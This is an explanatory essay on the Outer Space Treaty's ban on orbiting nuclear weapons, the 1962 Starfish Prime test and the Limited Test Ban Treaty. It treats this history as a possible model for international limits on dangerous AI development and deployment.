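# The Cold War ban on nuclear weapons in orbit as a model for limiting dangerous AI

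## The space race, the treaty and the comparison with AI

Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union had each declared in 1963 that they would not do this, and the treaty made the promise binding. Both were then building better rockets, more warheads and more military satellites as fast as they could, and neither had the right to look inside the other's spacecraft.

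The episode is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because the problem looks similar. Rival companies and governments are quickly developing a powerful technology, some uses of it may be dangerous for everyone, and no competitor can easily check what the others are doing.

### From Sputnik to the treaty

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a modified R-7, the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) argues that the real achievement was military, because the launch demonstrated rockets that could deliver nuclear weapons over very long distances.

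Attempts to keep weapons out of space began shortly before Sputnik. According to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the United States proposed international verification of the testing of space objects in early 1957, and the Western powers included an inspection system for outer space in a wider disarmament offer that August. The Soviet Union, which was testing its ICBM and preparing its satellite, did not accept.

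On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. The flight showed that Soviet engineers could put a load of nearly five tonnes into orbit and bring part of it down on their own territory, which is close to what a bomb-carrying satellite would have to do. Meanwhile, talks on space had stalled. President Eisenhower had suggested in September 1960 that the principles of the Antarctic Treaty, which keeps that continent free of military activity, should apply to space. The Soviet Union would agree to restrict space to peaceful uses only if the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept short- and medium-range missiles. The Western powers refused, saying this would upset the military balance.

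In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

On 19 September 1963, Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the United Nations General Assembly that his country wanted to conclude a ban on orbiting nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union no longer asked for concessions on the American bases in return. The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, said the United States did not intend to orbit such weapons. On 17 October, the Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1884, which welcomed both statements and called on all states to refrain from orbiting nuclear weapons. The resolution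 did not provide for inspection.

Accounts differ on what made the orbital ban possible. The U.S. Department of State dates the change in the Soviet position from the test ban, while the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Outer Space Treaty* traces renewed interest at the United Nations to the Cuban missile crisis. The dates fit both accounts, so they cannot settle which event mattered more.

The resolution was a non-binding recommendation. In June 1966 both governments submitted drafts of a treaty. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. The United States accepted the wider scope. Without that concession, the treaty might have protected the Moon but left Earth orbit, where a weapon would have been far more useful, covered only by the resolution. The treaty opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on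 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October.

The treaty had 118 parties in August 2026, according to the Secure World Foundation (2026). Older counts are lower because states are still joining. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* counted 115 in June 2024, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* has since added Uzbekistan, Latvia and, in October 2025, Malaysia. All nine nuclear-armed states are parties. China, the main US rival in AI, joined in December 1983. Any party may leave on one year's notice.

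### A missile's path and an orbit

Article IV depends on a distinction between two ways of moving through space. An ICBM's engines burn for a few minutes, and then the warhead coasts like a thrown stone along an arc that rises more than a thousand kilometres above the Earth and comes down on the target. A flight of 10,000 kilometres takes about half an hour, most of it in space. But once the engines stop, the warhead is already on a path to the ground and will reach it without further action.

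An object in orbit is falling too, but it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it at the same rate. At a height of 200 kilometres, this takes a speed of about 7.8 kilometres per second. In one second the object falls roughly 4.6 metres towards the Earth, and its circular path curves down by the same amount over the 7.8 kilometres it travels. It therefore keeps its height and circles the planet about every hour and a half until thin air or a rocket slows it. A weapon in orbit needs a further command to fire a braking rocket at the right moment, so that it drops into the atmosphere and hits its target on the ground.

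A warhead on a 10,000-kilometre flight leaves its rocket at a little over 7 kilometres per second, around nine-tenths of the speed needed for orbit. A country with a good ICBM therefore has most of the technology it needs to launch a satellite, and the reverse is also true. This is why no agreement could have separated civilian from military rocketry on the basis of the rocket alone.

A missile stays on the ground until somebody decides to use it, while a weapon in orbit is deployed for as long as it stays up, even in peacetime. Experts who met in Geneva in May 2026 thought this was the main reason for treating the two differently. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's summary of their discussion, *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), lists shorter warning, doubt about the owner's intentions, and pressure to use the weapon before an enemy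 destroys it as risks.

Some weapons fall between ICBMs and weapons stationed in orbit. In the 1960s the Soviet Union developed what Western analysts called a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS), a missile that put its warhead on an orbital path and brought it down before it completed a full circuit. According to an essay in The Space Review, the warhead could approach the United States from the south, which American early-warning radars did not cover. On one expert reading of Article IV, an object is "in orbit" only after completing at least one circuit, which puts ICBMs clearly outside the ban and makes FOBS a borderline case.

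### What Article IV forbids and what it leaves free

In the first paragraph of the article, states promise not to put any object that carries nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit around the Earth. They also promise to keep these weapons off the Moon and other celestial bodies, and not to station them anywhere else in space, such as in an orbit around the Sun.

The treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction", but the Arms Control Association notes that the term is commonly understood to include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The lack of a definition has mattered little for nuclear weapons because the treaty names them explicitly.

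A second paragraph sets a stricter rule for the Moon and other celestial bodies, which states may use only for peaceful purposes. It forbids military bases, military manoeuvres and tests of any type of weapon there. These restrictions do not apply in orbit around the Earth, so a state may put a gun on a satellite.

The permitted activities make a long list:

- Missiles with nuclear warheads may pass through space on their way to a target. Had the treaty forbidden this, it would have outlawed the ICBMs on which both sides were coming to rely.
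- Conventional weapons may go into orbit, and a state may design them to attack targets in space or on the ground. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *International Legal Agreements Relevant to Space Weapons* adds that there is no ban on anti-satellite weapons based on the ground, in the air or, if they are conventional, in space.
- Satellites may serve armed forces in other ways, for instance by photographing an enemy's airfields or relaying orders. They may also carry nuclear reactors for power, because the article prohibits nuclear weapons and not nuclear material.
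- Development on the ground is free. The article has no rule on research, manufacture or storage. A government could design a bombardment satellite (one that carries a nuclear warhead and stays in orbit until ordered down onto a target), build it and keep it in a hangar without breaking Article IV.

The treaty's wording counts against the view of some analysts that its repeated references to peaceful purposes amount to a ban on every kind of weapon in space. The drafters included the phrase "exclusively for peaceful purposes" in the paragraph on celestial bodies but left it out of the paragraph on orbits.

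Article IV is thus a narrow ban. It covers one class of weapon in one set of places, and it applies only once a finished weapon leaves the Earth to stay in space.

### Two ways of checking

A state that gives up a weapon will want to know whether its rival has done the same. States in arms control agreements have used two main methods to check.

National technical means are a state's own instruments, such as photographic satellites, radars and listening posts, which it operates from outside the other side's territory. A state can use them without the other side's permission and without revealing much about itself, but they detect only what is observable from a distance. Radar can show that a rocket has been launched and what path its satellite follows, but the Geneva Centre for Security Policy notes that such tracking does not verify what the satellite carries. Only a few countries have advanced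 tracking systems, so the others must rely on what those countries report.

On-site inspection means sending people or instruments to the place or object being checked. For a ban on weapons in orbit, inspectors could examine a satellite at the launch site before it flies, or a second satellite could approach it in space and measure the radiation coming from it. These inspections can show whether a satellite carries a warhead, which radar cannot. But an inspector close enough to rule out a warhead may also learn how a secret reconnaissance satellite works. Specialists call this the transparency-security trade-off, because access sufficient to prove compliance may also give an adversary something to exploit.

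The amount of inspection an agreement needs depends partly on distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell the forbidden use of a technology from the permitted ones. A missile silo is easy to tell from a wheat field from above, but a satellite carrying a bomb may look the same as one of equal size in the same orbit carrying a camera.

The treaty gives its parties little help in checking compliance. They may visit one another's stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, after reasonable notice and on a reciprocal basis, but they have no such right for satellites in orbit. In *Passing Through or Power Play?*, Cardellini Leipertz (2025) calls this a verification gap, because the law prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit but provides no way to confirm that states obey. This is true of the treaty's text, but states can still watch with their own instruments. In 1963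 the American government judged its tracking good enough to detect launches and objects in orbit.

### The AI side of the comparison

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of software. A training run is the large computation that produces those numbers. The developer feeds in enormous quantities of text and other data, and the computer adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the model's errors. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The finished model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost.

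Deployment means putting the trained model to use. A company may let its own staff use a model, sell access to customers, supply it for a weapon system or release it to the public. Outsiders may not know about the internal use. If the company publishes the model's parameters, the model is called open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back.

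A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It may be unremarkable a year later, whereas a nuclear weapon built in 1967 still counts as a nuclear weapon. In December 2026 the strongest models available to the public come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind.

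The American and Soviet governments ran their countries' space programmes in the 1960s, and when they made their declarations in 1963, no third country had launched a satellite on its own rocket. By contrast, private companies train most frontier AI models. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. Few companies were active in space when the treaty was signed in 1967, but an AI agreement would depend heavily on an equivalent clause.

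Restraint on AI could begin at several stages. States could reserve certain military decisions, above all the use of nuclear weapons, for humans while using AI elsewhere in their armed forces. Developers could withhold a trained model from deployment if they find that it has dangerous capabilities, much as Article IV lets a state own a nuclear warhead but not place it in orbit. Governments could also limit training runs to prevent developers from creating the most capable models. Such limits would apply at an earlier stage than the space ban, since Article IV did not restrict the building of bombs or rockets.

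The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit while they continued to compete in space. Could rivals in AI also agree to ban a dangerous use of the technology while they compete in others?

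## What a nuclear bomb in orbit would have been worth

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a weapon that neither had put into orbit. How much they gave up depends on what a bombardment satellite could have done that an ICBM could not. American planners studied this between 1958 and 1963, and their papers show most of their reasoning, but the Soviet record is much thinner.

### The case for bombs in orbit

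The idea of an orbital weapon is older than the first satellite. In 1946 the Douglas Aircraft Company, whose research arm later became the RAND Corporation, studied what satellites could do for the armed forces. According to the history *The Province of All Mankind*, the company's analysts found that a satellite could come down on a target like a missile, but they saw more promise in reconnaissance, weather forecasting and communications. At a RAND conference in 1949, participants agreed that atomic warheads were too heavy for the rockets of the day.

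In 1958 Robert Buchheim of RAND explained to a committee of the US House of Representatives how bombing from orbit might work. Dropping a warhead straight down would take far too much propellant, because a rocket would have to cancel all the warhead's sideways speed. But Buchheim thought the problem "entirely reasonable" if the warhead could travel several thousand miles on its way down. A rough calculation that ignores air resistance supports this. Slowing a warhead by about 100 metres per second at a height of 160 kilometres would bring it to the ground a quarter of the way round the world in about 22 minutes, compared with about half an hour for an ICBM.

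The US Air Force ran its own studies in Los Angeles, with titles such as "Strategic Orbital System" and "Earth Satellite Weapon System". Most are still secret. In public, supporters argued that warheads in orbit would be minutes from their targets, would be hard for an enemy to find and hit, and would need few crews and ground bases.

They also argued that the weapon would survive a surprise attack. An enemy's first strike might destroy bombers and missiles on the ground, so a president would have only minutes after a radar alarm to decide whether to launch them. Frank Bristow of the Los Angeles Times wrote that weapons in space, relatively safe from such a strike, would give leaders "the freedom to wait" and check the alarm.

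Thomas Schelling, an economist and a leading American thinker on arms control, made the most careful argument in a chapter on bombardment satellites in Goldsen's *Outer space in world politics* (1963). He argued that if the United States added the satellites to its bombers, missiles and submarines, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could be less sure of getting away with a surprise attack, and war would become less likely. He did not expect the satellites to replace those other forces. Schelling therefore thought that governments should judge the weapon on its merits, and he blamed the public outcry against it on "intellectual laziness".

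Many people saw a ban as a test of whether the superpowers were serious about disarmament. Schelling compared them to someone who gives up smoking for health reasons and sticks to the resolution even after learning that smoking is healthy.

### One satellite and one target

The 22 minutes count only from the moment the braking rocket fires. Before that, the satellite has to be in the right place, and Kepler's formula for the time of one circuit shows how seldom it would be:

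T = 2π√(a³/μ)

Here *a* is the distance from the centre of the Earth to the satellite, and μ is a constant for the strength of the Earth's gravity, about 398,600 km³/s². For a satellite 160 kilometres up, *a* is 6,378 + 160 = 6,538 kilometres. The formula gives about 5,260 seconds, or 88 minutes.

The satellite's orbit stays almost fixed in space while the Earth turns beneath it. The Earth turns about 22 degrees during each 88-minute orbit, so each pass lies that far west of the one before. That is about 2,400 kilometres at the equator and almost 1,900 at the latitude of New York.

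Suppose the satellite flies over the poles and its warhead can reach targets up to 500 kilometres to either side of its path. It crosses New York's latitude about 33 times a day, half of them going north and half going south. Neighbouring northbound paths are almost 1,900 kilometres apart there, and each covers a strip 1,000 kilometres wide, so the chance that one of the day's northbound passes comes within reach of the city is a little over a half. The same is true of the southbound passes, which gives an average of about one usable pass a day. A commander who gave the order just after a usable pass would wait many hours for the next, whereas an ICBM could be launched immediately.

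More satellites would shorten the wait for a chance to strike New York. A dozen, evenly spaced, would provide one about every two hours, and around ninety would provide one every 15 minutes. At any moment, most of the satellites would be over oceans or other continents.

In July 1963, American intelligence analysts estimated that 10 to 25 Soviet nuclear weapons in orbit could threaten American cities, but would need several hours to strike because they would have to wait for their orbits to bring them near their targets. To hit 10 to 25 targets within an hour or two, they estimated, the Soviet Union would need 80 to 200 weapons in orbit, about eight for each target. The State Department printed their estimate as *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63, July 15* (1963). Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, used numbers of a similar size in October 1963, when he told senior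 officials that 100 to 500 objects in orbit would be a reason to worry, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*.

### Cost, accuracy and safety

Satellites in low orbits also need frequent replacement. The analysts expected a Soviet weapon to last about a week at 185 kilometres and several months at 555 kilometres. They put the price of one satellite at about $50 million, and of keeping one in orbit all the time at $100 million a year or more. They also costed several larger forces:

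| Force | Development | Initial investment | Each year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 weapons in orbit, existing types of rocket | included in investment | about $1 billion | $0.5–1 billion |
| 10–25 very large weapons in orbit | about $2 billion | $0.5–1.5 billion | $0.5–1.5 billion |
| 80–200 very large weapons in orbit | $2–3 billion | $4–12 billion | $4–12 billion |
| Small force kept ready on the ground | not given | $0.5–1.5 billion | as little as $0.1 billion |

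The analysts believed the Soviet Union was spending $6–6.5 billion a year on all its long-range bombers, missiles and missile submarines, excluding research and development. The largest orbital force could have cost almost twice that. The force of 10 to 25 weapons would have cost more than five times as much over five years as the same number of large ICBMs in hardened shelters. These were rough figures that applied American costs to Soviet factories, but even if they were off by a factor of two or three, the orbital weapons would still have cost more than the ICBMs.

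Schelling's argument requires only the smaller force, because a country retaliating against cities can take several hours to do it. The high price does not entirely refute the argument either, because five times as many ICBMs would still share the weaknesses of ICBMs, and Schelling wanted a force that an attacker would have to defeat in some other way. But the United States already had such a force in its Polaris submarines, which carried nuclear missiles and were very hard to find at sea.

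Accuracy was another difficulty. A satellite travels 7.8 kilometres a second, so if its braking rocket fires one second late, the warhead lands roughly that far beyond the target. The analysts thought Soviet engineers could build a weapon to land within 9 to 19 kilometres of its target half the time. This was plausible because a Soviet capsule carrying dogs had landed within about 11 kilometres of its intended landing point in August 1960. With a very large warhead, that would be accurate enough to use against a city. Destroying a protected missile base would require landing within about two kilometres of it, and the analysts did not expect the Soviet Union to have a full force that accurate until after 1970.

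A steeper descent would be more accurate, but it takes more propellant. A warhead orbiting at 160 kilometres has to slow by more than 600 metres per second to come down within a twelfth of the Earth's circumference instead of a quarter. The analysts calculated that, for one Soviet rocket, the steeper descent would reduce the weight left for the warhead from 11,100 to 7,400 pounds.

The bomb would have had to descend from orbit before exploding to do much damage on the ground. The analysts expected an explosion 185 kilometres up to cause almost no blast or fallout on the ground, and too little heat to start fires. It might black out radio and radar over thousands of miles, but they had too little data to be sure.

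An armed satellite would also endanger its owner. If controllers lost contact with it, it would eventually fall at an unpredictable point along its orbit, possibly in their own country. The analysts were almost certain that Soviet designers would add devices to disarm or destroy the warhead in that case. They also expected the designers to want a way to bring warheads home, which would add still more weight. Nobody in the 1960s could inspect or repair a bomb in orbit the way technicians could service a missile in its silo.

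Opinions differed on how easily an enemy could destroy the satellites. Supporters expected speed, altitude and disguise to protect the satellites. *The Role of Space Weapons in a Future War* (Korenevskiy, 1962), a survey of American ideas written for a top-secret Soviet military journal, described proposals to add many decoys, cover the satellites against radar and paint them black. It also mentioned booby traps against anyone who tried to disable them.

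Critics answered that interceptors could destroy an orbiting bomb. According to *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons*, this argument mattered less in Washington than cost, accuracy, reliability and control. An orbiting bomb was still vulnerable, because a satellite returns on a predictable path and an enemy would have weeks of peacetime to track it. The analysts thought that if the United States shot down a Soviet bomb in orbit, nearly all governments would see this as a legitimate reply.

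### What American officials concluded

Most official assessments of the weapon were unfavourable. In April 1961 the Pentagon's directorate for research and engineering advised that the United States need not take "bombs in orbit" very seriously (DDRE 1961). Soviet ICBMs carrying devices to confuse the defences could already get through, so an attacker had little reason to try anything more complicated.

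The intelligence agencies reached a similar view in their 1962 joint estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet Space Program*. They concluded that the military effectiveness of an orbital weapon "would be minimal" in the near term (quoted in *The Province of All Mankind*). The agencies thought that a Soviet development model could appear as early as 1965, and that Moscow might orbit a weapon for propaganda. They also admitted that their ability to identify Soviet military space programmes was poor.

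The July 1963 estimate extended the judgement to 1965–1970, predicting that orbital weapons would do worse than ICBMs in reaction time, working life, reliability, vulnerability, accuracy and choice of targets. The CIA's *Soviet Antisatellite Capabilities* gives much the same list and adds the owner's control over the weapon. This agreement counts for less than it seems to, because the agencies shared information and drew on one another's work. The physical arguments are stronger evidence, since the wait for a usable pass does not depend on anyone's knowledge of Soviet plans.

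In the State Department's *Planning Implications for National Security of Outer Space in the 1970s*, an interagency committee foresaw no orbital weapon that would radically change the military balance in America's favour. It still recommended research, and wanted the government to reconsider if such a weapon appeared and no binding agreement prohibited it.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of putting nuclear weapons in orbit, which suggests they thought such weapons might one day compete with missiles. But part of their interest was in small nuclear weapons that might have been used for missile defence. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Congress that if a warhead in space ever offered a military advantage, the United States should be able to put one there quickly.

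### Soviet boasts and Soviet calculations

A single bomb in orbit might have had political value even if it had almost no military value. The July 1963 estimate compares it to a "sword of Damocles", because people might fear a bomb passing overhead more than an equally deadly missile on the ground. The analysts thought prestige was the most likely motive for a Soviet launch in the next year or two, especially after the retreat from Cuba. They put the chance of such a launch at less than even, since it would also cause resentment and might set off a large American military programme in space.

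Khrushchev had already used the threat without launching anything. On 9 December 1961 he told a trade union congress in Moscow that a country able to land the spaceships of Yuri Gagarin and Gherman Titov could send up other "payloads" and land them wherever it wanted. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet "Orbital Rockets"* (1965), an American government review of Soviet statements, treats this as the first hint of an orbital bomb by a top Soviet leader. In March 1962 Khrushchev claimed to have a "global rocket" that could fly round the world in any direction. Early in 1963, a Soviet general and a marshal announced in identical words that rockets could now be launched from satellites on command. These statements are good evidence of what Moscow wanted foreigners to believe, but we can infer little from them about how much its planners valued the weapon.

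Korenevskiy's article contains no Soviet estimate of cost or accuracy, even though it was written for senior officers and reached the CIA only through a secret source. It discusses American plans for hundreds or thousands of bomb-carrying satellites and the expense of defending against them, but calls only for further study.

Soviet officers who wrote in public usually attributed technical judgements to foreigners. In April 1964 Engineer-Colonel Trofimov reported in Red Star, the army newspaper, that "foreign specialists" expected orbital rockets to be much less reliable than ICBMs, and that an attacker would need considerably more of them for each target. Some of them thought the extra weapons were worth having because they would be harder for missile defences to stop. A year earlier in Red Star, Colonel Glazov had mocked British newspapers for calling a Soviet orbital bomb less attractive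 than an ordinary missile. In the same article he dismissed American threats from space, partly because space rockets have to lift more weight to a greater height and so need more powerful engines.

These passages show that Soviet officers knew the main objections, but not whether the leadership accepted them. In July 1963 American analysts had no direct evidence of any Soviet plan to orbit a bomb, though the Soviet Union had begun work on FOBS in 1961. FOBS missiles would stay on the ground until war came, which avoided the expense of keeping warheads in orbit. They could also get around American radar, and either advantage could explain the choice.

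## The 1962 nuclear test in space and the test ban that followed

The United States and the Soviet Union had both exploded nuclear weapons in space before they promised to keep them out of orbit. The largest explosion, an American test called Starfish Prime, damaged American, British and Canadian satellites in 1962. In August 1963 the Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited such tests. The record of the negotiations only partly supports the idea that a visible accident brought about the ban. If one did, the AI incidents of 2026 might also encourage restraint.

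### From Argus to Starfish Prime

In late 1957 Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, was working on ways to hold hot particles in place with a magnetic field. He suggested that the Earth's magnetic field could trap electrons from a nuclear explosion in the same way, and that a dense enough shell of them might disable Soviet missiles. In August and September 1958 the US Navy exploded three bombs of one or two kilotons each high above the South Atlantic. These tests, called Project Argus, confirmed that the field trapped the electrons.

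That November, President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, told him that such electrons might damage electronics in space and make the region temporarily deadly to people, according to *The Province of All Mankind*. The American government therefore knew of the danger more than three years before Starfish Prime.

On 27 October 1961, soon after a three-year pause in testing broke down, the Soviet Union also exploded two 1.2-kiloton bombs at heights of 150 and 300 kilometres. Its engineers wanted to know how nuclear explosions would affect the missile defences they were building.

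The United States then prepared a test about a thousand times as powerful. Some European scientists predicted that it would seriously damage the natural radiation belts, rings of fast particles around the Earth that the physicist James Van Allen had discovered in 1958. President Kennedy promised reporters "very careful scientific deliberation" (Arms Control Wonk, 2006). In May 1962 he joked that "Van Allen says it is not going to affect the belt" (National Geographic, *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space*).

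Starfish Prime exploded at 11 p.m. Honolulu time on 8 July 1962 (9 July in Greenwich). A Thor rocket had carried the 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. On Oahu, roughly 1,400 kilometres away, hundreds of streetlamps went out and burglar alarms rang. Communications between the United States and Australia failed for about twenty minutes.

### How the bomb filled a radiation belt

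Wilmot Hess, a NASA physicist, described what happened next in *The Man-Made Radiation Belts*:

1. The bomb split uranium nuclei into unstable fragments, which gave off fast electrons. The debris expanded at about 500 kilometres per second, so many of the electrons appeared far from the explosion.
2. The Earth's magnetic field bent each electron's path into a tight circle around a field line. Towards the poles the lines crowd together, and the stronger field there turned the electron back. It bounced between north and south about once a second.
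3. The field is slightly weaker on the side of each small circle farther from the Earth, so the electron curved less there and drifted sideways. A typical electron drifted eastward around the world in about an hour.
4. Electrons with different energies drifted at different speeds, and within a few hours they had spread into a blanket around the whole planet.

Radio observations confirmed the drift. Circling electrons give off radio noise, which an observatory in Peru, far to the east of the explosion, first picked up after six minutes. At Wake Island, to the west, the noise peaked after 25 minutes.

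The electrons lasted about a year on average on magnetic field lines that rise about 1,900 kilometres above the equator, but only a few days on lines that rise to about 9,600 kilometres. Van Allen's reassurance was partly right, because Hess found no large change in the natural protons. But the explosion had added a new belt with more electrons, at higher energies, than the natural one.

In the densest part of the new belt, about a billion electrons struck each square centimetre every second. Hess estimated that a dose of roughly 10 trillion per square centimetre would cut an ordinary solar cell's output by a fifth, enough to make a normally designed satellite fail. A satellite that stayed there would receive that dose in less than three hours, and one that spent only 2 per cent of its time there would receive it in about six days.

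### Damage to satellites

*Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack*, a 2010 report by Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, lists nine damaged satellites in a table, though its text says "at least eight". Only four of the nine were in orbit when the bomb exploded. Popular accounts sometimes say that the test damaged eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, but the eight include satellites launched later.

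| Satellite | Launched | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transit 4B | November 1961 | Stopped transmitting 24 days after the test |
| TRAAC | November 1961 | Stopped transmitting after 36 days |
| OSO-1 | March 1962 | Solar panels lost power |
| Ariel 1 | April 1962 | Power first failed within 104 hours; worked intermittently until November |
| Telstar 1 | 10 July 1962 | Command system failed completely in February 1963 |
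| Alouette 1, Explorer 14, Explorer 15, Anna 1B | September–October 1962 | Damage to solar cells or faults in power and electronics |

The satellites in the last row are weaker evidence of damage from Starfish Prime, because they may also have been exposed to electrons from three Soviet tests in October and November 1962. Other sources give different counts. Wenaas (1978), in *Spacecraft Charging Effects on Satellites Following Starfish Event*, attributes the early failure of at least four satellites to Starfish Prime. *The Province of All Mankind* lists the weather satellite TIROS 5 among the satellites damaged, but Wenaas found no evidence that the test damaged it, and one of its cameras had failed the day before.

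The test mainly harmed the United States and its partners because the electrons drifted through everyone's orbits and the United States had the most satellites. Conrad and colleagues list roughly two dozen satellites launched before the test, only four of them Soviet. Soviet satellites may also have withstood the radiation better because their electronics sat inside thick pressurised containers. Other failures on both sides may still be secret.

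Ariel 1 was Britain's first satellite, built by NASA to carry British experiments. In September Lord Hailsham, the British science minister, wrote to his prime minister about the satellite, "Although badly wounded in his solar paddles, he is not quite dead." The following summer Hailsham went to Moscow to negotiate the test ban.

### Kennedy and the astronauts

Earlier in 1962 NASA had said nuclear tests would take priority over Project Mercury, its first programme of crewed flights. After Starfish Prime, Kennedy reversed that priority. On 5 September he discussed the danger to Walter Schirra, the next astronaut due to fly, with defence, atomic energy and NASA officials. The Miller Center's *Meeting on the DOMINIC Nuclear Test Series* lists NASA's head, James Webb, among those at the meeting, which was taped at the White House. The next day, according to the State Department's *Record of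 Action, 504th NSC Meeting, September 6*, Kennedy decided that the test schedule could be changed to fit the Mercury launch.

Radiation from Starfish Prime posed little danger at Schirra's altitude. Hess estimated that an astronaut on a six-orbit flight one week after the test would have received about one roentgen, less than some chest X-rays gave at the time, and the dose had fallen further by the time Schirra flew on 3 October. The belt was dangerous at higher altitudes. At about 1,600 kilometres over the equator, an astronaut behind heavy shielding would have received 24 roentgens an hour, and a total dose of about 500 roentgens would be lethal.

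A few days after the flight, an Air Force spokesman said the radiation would have killed Schirra if he had flown above 640 kilometres. By Hess's figures, a shielded astronaut would have received about 216 roentgens during nine hours in the middle of the belt, so the spokesman was either assuming a thinner shield or exaggerating.

Kennedy's caution may have delayed the test programme very little. A failed launch in July had wrecked the pad on Johnston Island, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting With President Kennedy* records that a new one would be ready in September for use in October. The tests resumed soon after Schirra landed. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) lists four American high-altitude explosions between 20 October and 4 November. All were smaller and lower than Starfish Prime.

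Those dates overlap with the Cuban missile crisis. On 22 October, the day Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, the Soviet Union exploded a 300-kiloton bomb 290 kilometres above Kazakhstan. The electromagnetic pulse fused about 560 kilometres of telephone line and started a fire that burned down a power plant. Again, the testing country had damaged its own property. Neither government stopped testing immediately because of the damage or the crisis.

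### Protest and propaganda

Foreign criticism of nuclear explosions in space had begun with Argus, which the New York Times revealed in March 1959. The British astronomer Bernard Lovell wrote of his "dismay" that anyone would interfere with natural processes around the Earth before scientists had studied them. In 1962 the American government surveyed foreign press and radio reaction to the high-altitude tests, and the survey is in the JFK Library's *Nuclear weapons* file. *The Province of All Mankind* concludes that the damage hurt America's claim to lead in the peaceful use of space.

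Khrushchev had long sought propaganda credit for stopping tests. In March 1958, after completing a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt, which put pressure on Washington to follow. Eisenhower had already complained in 1954 that "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But the Soviet Union was the first to break the pause, in 1961, and it had exploded bombs in space before Starfish Prime, so other governments had little reason to think it objected to such tests in principle.

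### What the Limited Test Ban Treaty covered

American, British and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests since October 1958. That summer, experts from both sides had concluded in Geneva that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But earthquakes could produce signals similar to those of underground explosions, so detecting a signal did not prove that there had been a test.

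The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Burr and Montford (2003) trace the usual US demand for 20 visits a year to a plan to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three, and for a time in 1961–62 it would accept none.

By early 1963 the American offer had fallen to seven inspections, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The two sides were still a few inspections apart and had not agreed on how the inspectors would work. Khrushchev called the Western scientists who wanted inspection a cover for spies. In his memoirs he gave another reason for opposing inspection, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

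The treaty that the three governments signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963 avoided the problem by allowing underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders, which outsiders could measure. The parties would use their own instruments to check for banned tests. The treaty banned nuclear explosions in space but did not mention stationing nuclear weapons there, an issue the United States and the Soviet Union took up that autumn.

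The test ban's scope depended on what officials believed they could observe, and those beliefs were sometimes wrong. In 1959 American scientists produced data suggesting that underground tests were much harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. The data hardened the American demand for inspection, though Burr and Montford note that the data were wrong.

Tests in space were not always easy to detect. American and Canadian satellites measured electrons from the large Soviet explosions of 1962, but Argus had stayed secret for about six months, until newspapers revealed it. Before then, two Soviet scientists could only suggest that some of the radiation they had measured might be artificial. The United States launched its first satellites designed to detect nuclear explosions in space in October 1963, two months after the test ban was signed. When the governments accepted the ban,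 they could expect to notice a large explosion near the Earth, but perhaps not a small or distant one.

### Did the accident lead to the ban?

Worry about harm alone or about cheating alone could explain the treaty's scope equally well. Radiation that escapes from a test harms other people and also reveals the test to them, so the tests that caused the most alarm were often the easiest to detect. Underground tests usually neither harmed people elsewhere nor revealed themselves in this way.

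During the negotiations, Kennedy was prepared to ban underground tests as well if the Soviet Union accepted enough inspections, so the difficulty of verifying compliance better explains why the treaty left them out. Military opposition may also have contributed, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only on conditions that included continued underground testing.

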